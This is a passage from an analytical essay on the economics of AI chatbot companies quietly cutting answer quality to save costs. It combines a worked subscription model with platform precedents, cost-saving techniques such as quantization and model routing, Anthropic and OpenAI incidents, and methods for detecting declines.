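The same idea can be applied to a monthly subscription. A user pays p a month. Good service costs the company H a month and poor service costs L. The company treats a dollar it expects next month as worth d today, where d is a little less than 1. It discounts the future because money now is worth more than money later, and because any user may leave for unrelated reasons. If the company provides good service, the user is worth

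(p − H) / (1 − d).

If it provides poor service, it earns more each month, but each month there is a chance q that the user notices and leaves. The user is then worth

(p − L) / (1 − d(1 − q)).

Comparing the two shows that cutting quality pays when

q < (1 − d)(H − L) / (d(p − H)).

Suppose, using illustrative numbers not drawn from any real company, that p is $20, H is $12, L is $8 and d is 0.95. A user is then worth $160 with good service and $240 with poor service that is never noticed. Cutting quality is profitable only if q is below about 2.6% a month. At that rate, the average user takes more than three years to notice and leave. A subscriber who earns the company a healthy margin is therefore well protected, unless the cut is very hard to see.

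The protection depends heavily on the other numbers, as the table shows.

| Case | Price | Good service | Poor service | d | Cutting pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 | $12 | $8 | 0.95 | 2.6% |
| Company in a hurry for money | $20 | $12 | $8 | 0.80 | 12.5% |
| Thin margin | $13 | $12 | $8 | 0.95 | 21% |
| Inference at half the cost | $20 | $6 | $4 | 0.95 | 0.8% |
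| User served at cost or at a loss | $12 or less | $12 | $8 | 0.95 | any value |

Rearranging the condition gives Shapiro's formula, except that the premium is now r(H − L)/q, where r = (1 − d)/d. If every user noticed poor service within a month, a margin of 21 cents would be enough to make good service the better choice. If only 1% noticed, the margin would have to be $21.

Small cuts in quality can also be profitable when large ones are not. A cut that saves 40 cents a month instead of $4 is worthwhile only if q is below about 0.26%, but users may well be less than a tenth as likely to notice it. A company could make a series of such cuts without any one of them driving many people away. A covert switch to a cheaper model may be hard to notice even when the saving is large. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), a study of how to pay AI providers, describes this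 as a constant temptation, because users cannot see which model is running and auditors find it hard to tell from the answers alone.

The model leaves out some things that protect users. It assumes each person discovers the problem alone, but a programmer who notices a decline may post about it and alert thousands. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) found that good companies end up with more customers even when people judge quality imperfectly after using the product, because fewer customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones. The model also leaves out the company's own wish to make something good, which Klein and Leffler ruled out by assumption.

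### Users who cost more than they pay

The last row of the table matters most for free chatbots. Suppose a user brings in $5 a month and good service costs $12. The company loses $7 a month, and the user is worth −$140 in total. With poor service the company loses only $3 a month, so the total is −$60 if the user never notices and −$3 if the user leaves at the first opportunity. The company has no margin to protect, and on these numbers it loses less money if the user leaves.

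Companies don't act as if they want free users to leave, because those users may be worth more than their current revenue. A free user may subscribe later, recommend the chatbot to a friend, or add to the audience that attracts advertisers and investors. This fits the model if p includes expected future revenue as well as present payments. On OpenAI's figures, a free user cost roughly $4.50 to serve in 2025, and a paying user now brings in about $200 a year. At a gross margin of 66%, that is about $130 of gross profit. So if one free user in 29 subscribed for a year, the gross profit would cover the cost of serving all 29 for a year.

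This does restrain the company, but less dependably than a margin it already earns. If the free version exists to produce subscribers, a slightly worse one may produce more of them. And the value of growth falls once most people who might use a chatbot already do.

### The cost of switching

Users who notice a decline may still stay, perhaps because they have work stored in the product or are used to it. Economists call such obstacles to leaving switching costs. Klemperer (1995), in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, surveyed how companies respond to them. A company can charge little now to win customers, or charge a lot to profit from those already locked in. Its choice depends partly on interest rates and the threat of new competitors. A company can make the same choice with quality, offering a generous service while it is growing and a poorer one afterwards, which is close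 to the first stages of Doctorow's account.

In most models, switching costs weaken competition and raise prices, though not all economists accept this as a general rule. Arie and Grieco, in *Who Pays for Switching Costs?*, describe a short-run effect that pushes prices down.

Switching costs affect q in the worked model, because q is the chance that a user notices poor service multiplied by the chance that they then leave. Suppose that 10% of users notice poor service each month. If half of those leave, q is 5%, and a user is worth $123 under poor service, compared with $160 under good service. If only one in five leaves, q is 2% and lowering quality is more profitable, even though users are just as well informed. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of AI vendors and the organisations that buy from them, in which monitoring does less to discipline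 a vendor when customers who find a fault can't easily switch. Disclosure is limited in the same way, since it can help people notice a decline without making it easier to leave.

### Amazon, Google and Meta

Earlier platforms offer some evidence on whether companies behave as the theory predicts. The best measurements of attention rents come from Amazon. *Behind the Clicks* (Rock, Strauss and colleagues, 2023; published in *Information Economics and Policy* in December 2024) compared the most-clicked adverts in Amazon's search results with the organic, or unpaid, results. In Rock's summary, these adverts were often 17% more expensive and a third less relevant than their organic counterparts. Adverts made up a quarter of the first page, and half of them repeated a product already in that page's organic results.

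On a page of 60 products, about 15 are adverts, and seven or eight of those duplicate products that Amazon's own ranking also put on the page. They are therefore hardly irrelevant, but they take up space that could have gone to something else, and the seller has paid for extra visibility that it may have partly earned already.

The study is good evidence that shoppers click on worse offers when Amazon places them prominently. In *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato attribute this to users relying on the platform to sort results for them. They define dominance as a platform's ability to disregard much of what it knows about the products and still make a profit. However, a 17% price difference does not prove that the shopper lost 17%, because a more expensive product may be better. The comparison is also between adverts and organic results, so it cannot show by itself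 that Amazon's search used to be better.

*Platform-Controlled Search and Distortions in Attention Allocation* (Cai, Gautier and Wolthoff, 2026) offers a reason why a platform would steer people this way. Buyers gain when sellers compete hard on price, but this competition reduces sellers' profits, from which the platform earns its revenue. A monopoly platform will therefore distribute buyers' attention differently from how they would want, even if it knows exactly what each of them would like.

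In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in United States v. Google that the company had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. He cited a 2020 study in which Google found that it would not lose search revenue if it significantly reduced the quality of its search results. Mehta treated this as a sign of monopoly power, since a company with serious rivals would expect its users to leave. In terms of the worked model, Google had measured something close to q and found it very small. The study does not show that Google went on to lower quality.

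Meta also measured how users respond to adverts. According to Rock, internal documents from the Federal Trade Commission's monopoly case against the company showed that adverts reduced the time people spent on its platform by around 7%. Meta called them a "tax on engagement". But a company that earns nearly all its money from adverts can easily accept that loss. Even a company that already had adverts and lost another 7% of users' time by adding more would earn more overall if its revenue per hour rose by about 8%.

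Judge James Boasberg, who decided the case in Meta's favour in November 2025, read the evidence differently. Meta had added features as well as adverts, and in his view "it is not clear that the company has reduced quality overall". The effect of adverts also depends on their quality and relevance, not only their number. Rock finds the evidence more mixed than the ruling suggests. The two readings differ partly because they rest on different comparisons. The 7% figure compares Meta's apps with the same apps without adverts, whereas Boasberg asked whether the whole product had become worse over time. As with the free version of ChatGPT, the two comparisons can give opposite results.

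The three cases support the theory's main prediction, that a platform can profit from lowering quality when users do not notice or will not leave. They provide weaker evidence that the platforms' products declined. All three companies also had far stronger market positions than any chatbot company has today.

### Competition between chatbots

A chatbot company that lowered quality would have to worry about rivals whose products are improving and getting cheaper. Ji and colleagues note that the price of inference has fallen sharply for models with comparable test scores. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which they cite, the price of GPT-3.5-level answers fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Anthropic's price cut for Fable 5.2 in 2026 continued the trend.

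Cheaper inference gives companies less reason to cut quality. In the table, halving both costs lowers the threshold from 2.6% to 0.8%, because cutting quality then saves less and puts more margin at risk. Ji and colleagues find a similar effect for advertising. When computing gets cheaper, the monopoly in their model improves its service and shows fewer adverts. Its total advertising revenue may still rise, because each remaining advert is worth more beside a better answer.

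Open-weight models add another kind of pressure. Their developers publish the trained networks, so anyone with suitable computers can run them, and the best are only months behind the leading closed models. Few people will run one at home, but any company can build a chatbot on one. This limits how bad a paid chatbot can become before users see that a free alternative is better. Shapiro found that raising the minimum quality in a market reduces the gain from cheating, and open-weight models may have that effect without regulation. In the worked model, if the worst service a company could get away with cost $11 instead of $8, cutting quality would be profitable only if q were below 0.7%.

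In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model of competing sellers, any quality that a second company can match ends up free, and the leader can charge only for what its rivals lack. That resembles what has happened to free chatbots, which now offer more than the free versions of 2025 did. The model also predicts that competition will make companies invest less in their best product, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's spending about $15 billion on research in 2025.

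Klein and Leffler's argument implies that competition can weaken the incentive to maintain quality. Competition makes leaving easier, which raises q, but it also pushes prices down towards costs, so a company has less profit to lose when users leave. At a price of $13 in the worked model, a company will maintain good service only if the average user who got poor service would notice and leave within about five months. Price wars between chatbots could therefore make hidden cuts in quality more tempting.

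People can also use several chatbots at once, which economists call multi-homing. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) discusses this practice in its case for letting services work together. Research on other platforms links lower switching costs to more switching and stronger competition, although some economists doubt that this always holds. Someone who puts the same question to ChatGPT and Gemini can also more easily notice when one has fallen behind, and move some questions to the other without closing an account.

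Some evidence suggests that a company loses business when people dislike its releases. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to its models, writing that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while OpenAI's rival Astra was impressive. But Anthropic's revenue rose by more than $5 billion that quarter. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with Fable's data retention rules and claims that demand is weaker in the summer. Anthropic was also cutting prices at the time. The figures are consistent with customers taking new work elsewhere, but they don't show how many left.

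### Memory, habit and defaults

Programmers can probably switch AI products more easily than other users. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex can import a user's past sessions from Claude Code and offers to convert their Claude Code settings. OpenCode, another coding agent, reads Claude Code's "skills" folder, and OpenHands reads the files that describe Claude Code's plugins. Programmers can also test whether code works, which makes a decline easier to spot. When Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026, their complaints led Anthropic to investigate and reverse the changes within weeks.

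*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI agents will make switching easier for other customers as well, by moving their data and testing that everything still runs. Lock-in disappears if that work was the only obstacle. Customers remain locked in by context they cannot take with them, such as a long history of interactions that has made the system better at serving them. Chatbot memory can become this kind of context. A user who has spent a year telling a chatbot about a family, an illness or a business would have to explain it all again to a rival chatbot, whose first answers might be worse even if its model were better.

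Memory makes a product hardest to leave for its heavy users. They are also the most likely to notice when it declines, so they may knowingly stay with a worse product. Light users can leave more easily but have less reason to pay attention to quality. Advertising may make leaving easier by discouraging personalisation. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, which Ji and colleagues cite, 27% said they would become less willing to use personalisation if adverts were introduced. Those who then used it less would also get less helpful answers. The survey measured what people expected to do, which may differ from what they do once the adverts arrive.

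Habit and defaults matter even when a user has nothing stored. Google's search rivals were free and easy to switch to, yet Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default on other companies' phones and browsers. It probably would not have paid so much if people readily changed their default search engine. Google can likewise put Gemini on Android phones, and Meta can put Meta AI in WhatsApp and Instagram, where people who have never chosen a chatbot will come across one.

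Competition therefore protects some users much better than others. A programmer on an expensive plan earns the company a good margin, notices problems quickly and can switch to a rival in an afternoon. Someone who uses a free chatbot because it came with their phone may have no other chatbot to compare it with, and the company would lose little or no income if they left.

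## Cutting the cost of each answer

In the worked model, a company could save $4 a month by giving a subscriber poor service instead of good. Real companies can save money like this in many ways. Some don't harm the user, while the harm from others depends on which questions the user asks and how well the company has guessed what answering them requires.

### Storing the model in fewer bits

A trained model consists of billions of numbers called parameters, and quantization stores each one in fewer bits. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB of memory. At 4 bits it takes up 50 GB, or slightly more in practice, because the compressed format also stores scaling factors for the parameters. On chips with 80 GB of memory, the 16-bit version needs at least three chips, while the 4-bit version fits on one and leaves room for users' conversations. The smaller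 version usually runs faster too, because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory.

The drawback is that the parameters have to be rounded. Sixteen bits can represent about 65,000 different values, but four bits can represent only 16. If those 16 values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Most of these errors are small and many cancel out. But they can change which word the model picks when it rated two almost equally, and one wrong word early in a long calculation can make the rest wrong. Engineers generally find that going from 16 bits to 8 loses very little. At 4 bits the loss depends much more on the method, the model and the task, so the loss on difficult problems can be larger than a good average score suggests.

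*‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), a collection of Reddit posts from late August on the critical blog The AI Downside, includes complaints from users that DeepSeek had been "nerfed", or weakened, when they reached it through some providers. Quantization is one possible explanation. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so several companies can sell access to the same model and each can compress it differently. They can also use different settings and instructions, and the users don't distinguish between these causes. None of the companies whose accounts are described below blames quantization for a decline.

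### Sending easy questions to a smaller model

Suppose a request costs 1 unit on a small model and 10 on a large one. A company that routes 70% of requests to the small model pays an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 units per request, 63% less than if the large model answered everything. The loss in quality depends on which requests it sends to the small model.

In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, 70 are easy and 30 are hard. Both models get all the easy ones right. The large model gets 27 of the hard ones right and the small model gets 12.

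| Who answers | Average cost | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Large model answers everything | 10 | 97 |
| Small model gets 70 requests, all easy | 3.7 | 97 |
| Small model gets 70, including 10 hard ones | 3.7 | 92 |
| Small model gets 70 picked at random | 3.7 | 86.5 |
| Small model gets 70, including all 30 hard ones | 3.7 | 82 |
| Small model answers everything | 1 | 82 |

A perfect router cuts costs by 63% with no loss of accuracy, while the worst possible router costs 3.7 times as much as the small model and is no more accurate. The average also doesn't show which users are affected. With random routing, someone who asks only easy questions notices no difference, while someone who asks only hard ones gets correct answers 55% of the time instead of 90%.

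The router has to estimate how hard a question is before any model has answered it. A cascade avoids this by trying the small model first and using the large one only if the first answer seems inadequate. In the example, a cascade would cost 4 units instead of 3.7 because the company pays for both models on the hard questions. It also needs a way to recognise an inadequate answer. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for cascade routing without a separate estimate of quality.

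### How OpenAI's router came and went

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as a system that switched automatically between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the router chooses a model based on the type of conversation, how complex the request seems, whether it needs tools, and any intention the user states outright. Jackson writes that there are indications OpenAI also routes by server load, which is not on that list, but cites no evidence for it.

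The quality of an answer depended a lot on the router's choice. Ethan Mollick, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), pointed out that GPT-5 with high reasoning effort ranked first in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, while GPT-5 with minimal effort ranked below GPT-4.1, an older model. Both were called GPT-5, and a user could get either within a single conversation.

The router broke on launch day. In a statement the next day, reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that it had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He promised to adjust the point at which the router switched models, make clearer which model was answering, and make it easier to ask for more thinking. On 12 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users got a choice between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and GPT-4o returned for everyone on a paid plan.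 OpenAI restricted GPT-4.5 to its most expensive plan "due to GPUs", the chips that run its models, though it seldom cites a shortage of computing power so plainly.

OpenAI also used routing for safety. In September 2025 it began testing the routing of sensitive and emotional conversations to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, according to a post by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted in Willison (2025). Users who had chosen GPT-4o objected. Where this replaced a fast model with one that reasons for longer, it will have raised OpenAI's costs. On 3 October, OpenAI started sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, after updating it to match the reasoning model in handling distress.

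OpenAI ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September 2026, nine months after doing so for free users. ChatGPT can still switch for safety reasons, and users can turn on more thinking themselves.

Futurism's *Being Stingy Stings* suggested in August 2025 that the router was a way to save money, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* suggested the same about its removal in December. They could both be right. Before GPT-5, paying users chose a model themselves, so a router could save money by giving them a cheaper one than they would have chosen. For free users the router raised costs, because it sent some of their questions to an expensive model they had not asked for. In the example above, removing the router would cut the average cost from 3.7 to 1 if nobody turned on reasoning manually.

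The evidence of a cost motive is little more than speculation for the launch, and stronger but still indirect for December. OpenAI said it was acting "to maximize choice", but it could have offered more choice by letting free users turn automatic switching on or off. It gave Plus and Pro subscribers that setting in June 2026, then withdrew it in September.

### Smaller models for free users

When OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the free default in August 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reported that the company was restricting free users to its weakest model. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than the previous free default, GPT-5.5 Instant. The Decoder accepted this but maintained that free users had lost all access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. The "Think" button in the free version makes Luna reason for longer but does not switch to a larger model.

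OpenAI tested the models on questions about finance, medicine and law. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, Luna gave 62% fewer answers containing a factual error, and Sol, the model for paying users, gave 68% fewer. If GPT-5.5 Instant made such errors in 20 of 100 answers, Luna would make them in about 7.6 and Sol in about 6.4. On this measure, free users gained far more from the switch to Luna than they lost by not getting Sol. The gap may be much wider on other tasks. The Decoder found the gap "hard to miss" in its own testing, and mentions a data analysis that the older Instant model got completely wrong but a larger reasoning model did not.

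Cost very likely played a part, since OpenAI describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and unlimited free chats would be hard to afford with a large model. But OpenAI used at least some of the saving to give free users more. A change to voice chats in September 2026 looks less generous. Subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, lost access to the voice model GPT-Live-1 and got up to three hours a day with its "mini" version instead. OpenAI said it was simplifying its daily limits.

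It can be hard to find out which model a free user is getting. OpenAI's release notes for 7 October 2026 name GPT-6 Luna, but its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, from later that month, names GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Thinking, remembering and writing less

A company can also keep the same model but have it do less work, most directly by reducing its reasoning effort. *BilliardPhys-Bench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning about billiards, found that GPT-5.4-Pro used roughly eight times as many tokens as GPT-5.4, mostly for reasoning. The Pro version is the same model with a deeper reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 was already good at predicting the final state but weak at working out the events that led to it, and extra reasoning helped most with the latter. Someone who only wanted to know where the balls ended up would therefore lose little on the cheaper setting.

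When OpenAI introduced a choice of thinking times in September 2025, it gave Plus subscribers a shorter default, Standard, and renamed the old default Extended. It shortened Standard in January 2026 and again, slightly, on 3 February. Each time it cited either users' preference for speed or its own unpublished tests. Users may well prefer faster answers, but they notice a slow answer immediately and may never find out that a quick one was wrong, so a company that follows their reactions will probably favour speed.

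Offering a choice doesn't entirely solve the problem, because most people keep the default. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium in March 2026, it added startup notices and a more visible selector, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at that setting. The users who complained evidently cared more about intelligence than speed.

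Shortening the context saves money because a model processes the earlier conversation again each time it replies. If every exchange adds 500 tokens, the model processes 500 for the first reply, 1,000 for the second and 10,000 for the twentieth, a total of 105,000. If the company keeps only the latest 2,000 tokens, the total falls to 37,000. But by the fifth exchange the model no longer has access to the first, in which the user may have mentioned a nut allergy. In February 2026 OpenAI moved in the other direction, at least for paying users, by raising the limit for ChatGPT's Thinking mode from 196,000 tokens to 256,000.

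Caching makes long conversations cheaper without shortening them. The company stores the results of processing the earlier text so it doesn't have to process that text again. Anthropic keeps these results only for a limited time, so resuming a Claude Code session after a long break is expensive. To reduce that cost, it tried to clear old reasoning from idle sessions in March 2026. The bug in that change, which kept deleting Claude's reasoning, also made the stored results useless at every turn, so the change probably increased computing use. Anthropic believes the loss of the stored results explains why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast.

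Finally, a company can make answers shorter. Generating text costs more than reading it, and Anthropic charges developers five times as much for each token Fable 5.2 generates as for each token they send. But it can be hard to tell whether a length limit makes answers worse. Anthropic added word limits to Claude Code's instructions in April 2026, and had found no loss in several weeks of internal tests. It found the 3% drop only after users complained, when it removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests.

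### Limits and retired models

Even on its $200 plan, ChatGPT automatically switches subscribers to a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort, when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro.

Users also notice limits more easily than most other ways of cutting costs. One paying user in The AI Downside's collection reported hitting the five-hour limit on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in less than an hour. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI announced by email that it would reduce the allowance for coding and other long tasks on the $200 plan without changing the price. A month later it cancelled the cut and doubled the allowance of subscribers who were already on the lower one. This brought them level with other subscribers, so the cut must have been by half. OpenAI gave no reason for the reversal, but the worked model predicts that a company will be most careful with customers like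 these, who pay a lot and could see exactly what they were losing.

An old model takes up memory on the company's chips even when few people use it, and retiring it frees that memory. OpenAI said in May 2026 that it was retiring models with limited usage to serve its newest ones better. It generally keeps a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing the successor, although it gave only 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. Users can still miss an old model when its successor is better on average, as the people who mourned Claude 3 did. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observed that even subtle changes can cause a backlash. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, OpenAI let paying users keep the older GPT-5.3 Instant for three months.

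### Anthropic's two postmortems

The best-documented declines are both Anthropic's, because it published a detailed postmortem, an engineering account of what went wrong, in each case.

The first began on 5 August 2025, according to Anthropic's notice to users, *Model output quality* (2025). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the postmortem. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A second, caused by a wrong setting on servers that use Google's chips, put odd characters and broken code into some answers. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. This bug interfered with how the model selected the next word, and affected the small model Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

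Anthropic wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." This is only the company's word, but its postmortem describes the faults precisely enough that an accident is a convincing explanation. Anthropic also admitted, as The Decoder reported, that its internal checks had missed the problems and that it identified them only after many users complained.

Cost may still have contributed indirectly. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, presumably in part because no single supplier can provide enough computing at an acceptable price. Each type of chip needs its own optimisations, any of which can go wrong. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered publicly whether the flexibility was worth the effect on customers.

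The Claude Code decline of March and April 2026 is harder to classify. The bug that erased Claude's reasoning was an accident, but Anthropic chose to lower the default effort and limit the length of answers. Neither decision contradicts the 2025 statement as worded, because they changed the product rather than the model, though that distinction may matter little to users whose programs no longer work.

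Anthropic appears to have been short of computing power at the time. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Anthropic had tightened usage limits at those hours, and it tested a $20 plan without Claude Code on about 2% of new subscribers. OpenAI, which is a competitor and not a neutral source, claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power.

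Anthropic nevertheless attributed the decline to specific technical causes. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave another reason for lowering the effort: users had complained that Claude consumed too many tokens. Tokens count against a subscriber's limit, so using fewer helps both the subscriber and Anthropic, and an outsider cannot tell the two motives apart. Anthropic then reset every subscriber's usage limits and raised the default effort for Opus 4.7 above the original level. Both steps required more computing, which suggests that saving it was not Anthropic's overriding aim.

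Estimates of the damage vary widely. The security company TrustedSec measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Anthropic's 3% figure covers only the word limits, so it doesn't contradict that result. Another security company, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. That is almost no change, but Veracode compared two models, while users were complaining about changes to a product.

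### Character.AI and the trouble with complaints

The evidence about Character.AI comes almost entirely from users. 404 Media attributes the changes to "unworkable economics" and regulation. The tighter limits probably save money, and the adverts bring in revenue. The filters and age checks look like a response to legal pressure. That pressure includes the families' lawsuits and one by the state of Pennsylvania over characters that claimed to be licensed medical professionals.

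The change of models is harder to interpret. One user said that the new set, PipSqueak 2, tends to narrate the action without taking much part in the dialogue, and the most popular comment in the feedback thread called it "way over dramatic". These complaints are about style, which might well result from either a cheaper model or an equally expensive one trained differently. The article doesn't give the running costs of either set.

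Expectations also change. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) attributed some of the disappointment with GPT-5 to AI companies' earlier promises. People also give chatbots harder tasks as they come to trust them, and then see more failures even if the chatbots haven't changed. Jackson describes an argument with Gemini, which insisted that a car's indicator was a complex LED array until Jackson sent a photograph of the bulb. An earlier version might have made the same mistake. Statistical tests are better than anecdotes like this for showing whether a product has changed.

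The table sorts the main cases by their likeliest explanation.

| Case | Likeliest explanation | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 router, August 2025 | Simpler product, possibly also a saving; the breakdown was an accident | Speculative on saving |
| Claude faults, August–September 2025 | Accident | Strong, though from the company itself |
| Routing of sensitive chats, September 2025 | Safety measure | Strong: it probably raised costs |
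| End of routing for free users, December 2025 | Deliberate saving | Moderate: the stated reason is unconvincing |
| Shorter thinking in ChatGPT, January–February 2026 | Deliberate for Standard, accident for Extended | OpenAI cites speed; saving is plausible |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Two deliberate trade-offs and one accident | Mixed: computing was scarce, but Anthropic reversed both trade-offs |
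| Character.AI, 2026 | Saving, safety measures and users' tastes | Weak for the change of models |
| Luna for free users, August 2026 | Deliberate saving, partly passed on to users | Fairly strong |
| Smaller allowance on the $200 plan, September 2026 | Deliberate saving, later cancelled | Fairly strong: same price for half the usage |

### Cheaper without being worse

Many savings don't reduce quality. Caching, when it works, gives the same answer for less computing. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than writing them one at a time. The rule for rejecting drafts keeps the output statistically the same as if the large model had worked alone. Better training can also make a small model outperform an older, larger one.

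Lower costs can also give people more access. In the routing example, a company that cuts its average cost from 10 to 3.7 can answer 2.7 times as many requests for the same money. People who would otherwise have reached their limit or had no service at all may be better off, even if the router makes some mistakes. OpenAI made this trade-off explicit with GPT-5-Codex-Mini, a smaller coding model that gave subscribers up to four times as much usage. Codex offered to switch to it once subscribers had used 90% of their allowance, and they could decline.

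Customers often want cheaper answers themselves. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, a consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Businesses like that may welcome a router or a lower default because it reduces their bill, provided they know about it and can check the results. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly price benefits only if the AI company passes on the saving as higher limits, faster replies or a better model.

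## How outsiders can detect a decline

A hidden cut in quality is profitable only if few users notice it and leave. Users miss real declines and report ones that haven't happened, so researchers have looked for tests that rely less on people's impressions.

### Why impressions mislead

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next. Suppose someone asks ten hard questions a week and the chatbot gets each one right 80% of the time. In about one week in eight, it will get at least four wrong. Among a million such users, that happens to roughly 120,000 every week, and only a few hundred of them need to post about it to create the appearance of a decline. People also remember a failure that wasted their afternoon better than the answers that were fine, and hardly anyone posts to say that a chatbot worked as usual.

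Complaints tend to follow new releases. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared Reddit posts from before and after several launches. After GPT-5 came out, the share of posts describing a decline in performance rose by 9.3 percentage points. Some of the people posting were right, since GPT-5's router broke on launch day, but a count of posts can't separate them from people who had simply expected more.

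Users' expectations also rise over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can reject both as bad. They used only the 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of fixed model versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1% across the whole sample. In 2024 the stronger model of a pair kept winning about as often as before, which suggests that voters could still tell better answers from worse ones but had become harder to satisfy. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote.

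Voters may also have been asking harder questions. The log doesn't include the text of the questions, so this remains possible, but the rise was still 1.30 points a month when the analysis covered only easy, single-turn questions in English. Arena's voters are unusually interested in AI. The study shows that complaints can grow while a model stays the same, but a particular complaint may still be right, as the complaints about Claude Code in 2026 were.

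Comparisons with unchanged models can help correct for this. Among 18 models with many votes, rejections on their own pairs rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. Subtracting the monthly changes seen on other models' pairs left only 0.19 points. A company or auditor that collects ratings could therefore keep including an old model and check whether the new one is declining relative to it.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

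By the summer of 2023 many users believed that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, which the company denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Gizmodo reported that, in the first version of the study, GPT-4 recognised prime numbers nearly every time in March but only 2.4% of the time in June.

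Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in that test was prime. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version almost always wrongly answered "prime" and the June version almost always correctly answered "composite". In their view, both versions were guessing, and only the guess had changed. They also objected that the coding test checked whether the output would run exactly as written, not whether the code was correct. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running.

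Chen and colleagues later revised the study to include 500 primes and 500 composites, and tested the code again with the extra text removed.

| GPT-4 test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, when told to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime or composite, without that instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Code passes exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code passes once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |

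The revised results support the critics on code, where the apparent collapse became an improvement from 52% to 70%. But there were only 50 problems, so even a rise that large could just about be due to chance.

The result on primes is harder to dismiss. The March version scored 84% on a balanced test, so it can't have been answering "prime" every time. The two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor removed any number with a factor below 30, which excluded about 95% of the composites in that range. The March version could identify 16,450 as composite because it ends in 0, but it was probably guessing at numbers like 1,147, which is 31 × 37.

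Most of the fall occurred because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a change in behaviour rather than capability. A model gets its capabilities from its initial training, which is too expensive to repeat. Later, cheaper training affects which of those capabilities it displays. A different prompt might have restored the earlier performance.

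They agreed that this was little comfort to people whose prompts no longer worked. If users of a deployed product can't easily get a behaviour back, the loss is real, even if the model could still produce it under other conditions. But the study gave no evidence that OpenAI had cut quality to save money, and its authors did not claim it had. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving. GPT-3.5, after all, had improved on the prime test from 49.6% to 76.2%.

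### How many questions a test needs

The simplest way to look for a decline is to ask a product the same kind of questions on two dates and compare the scores. *ChatLog* (2023), an early example, asked ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks every day or every month. It is hard to tell a real decline from chance variation in the scores.

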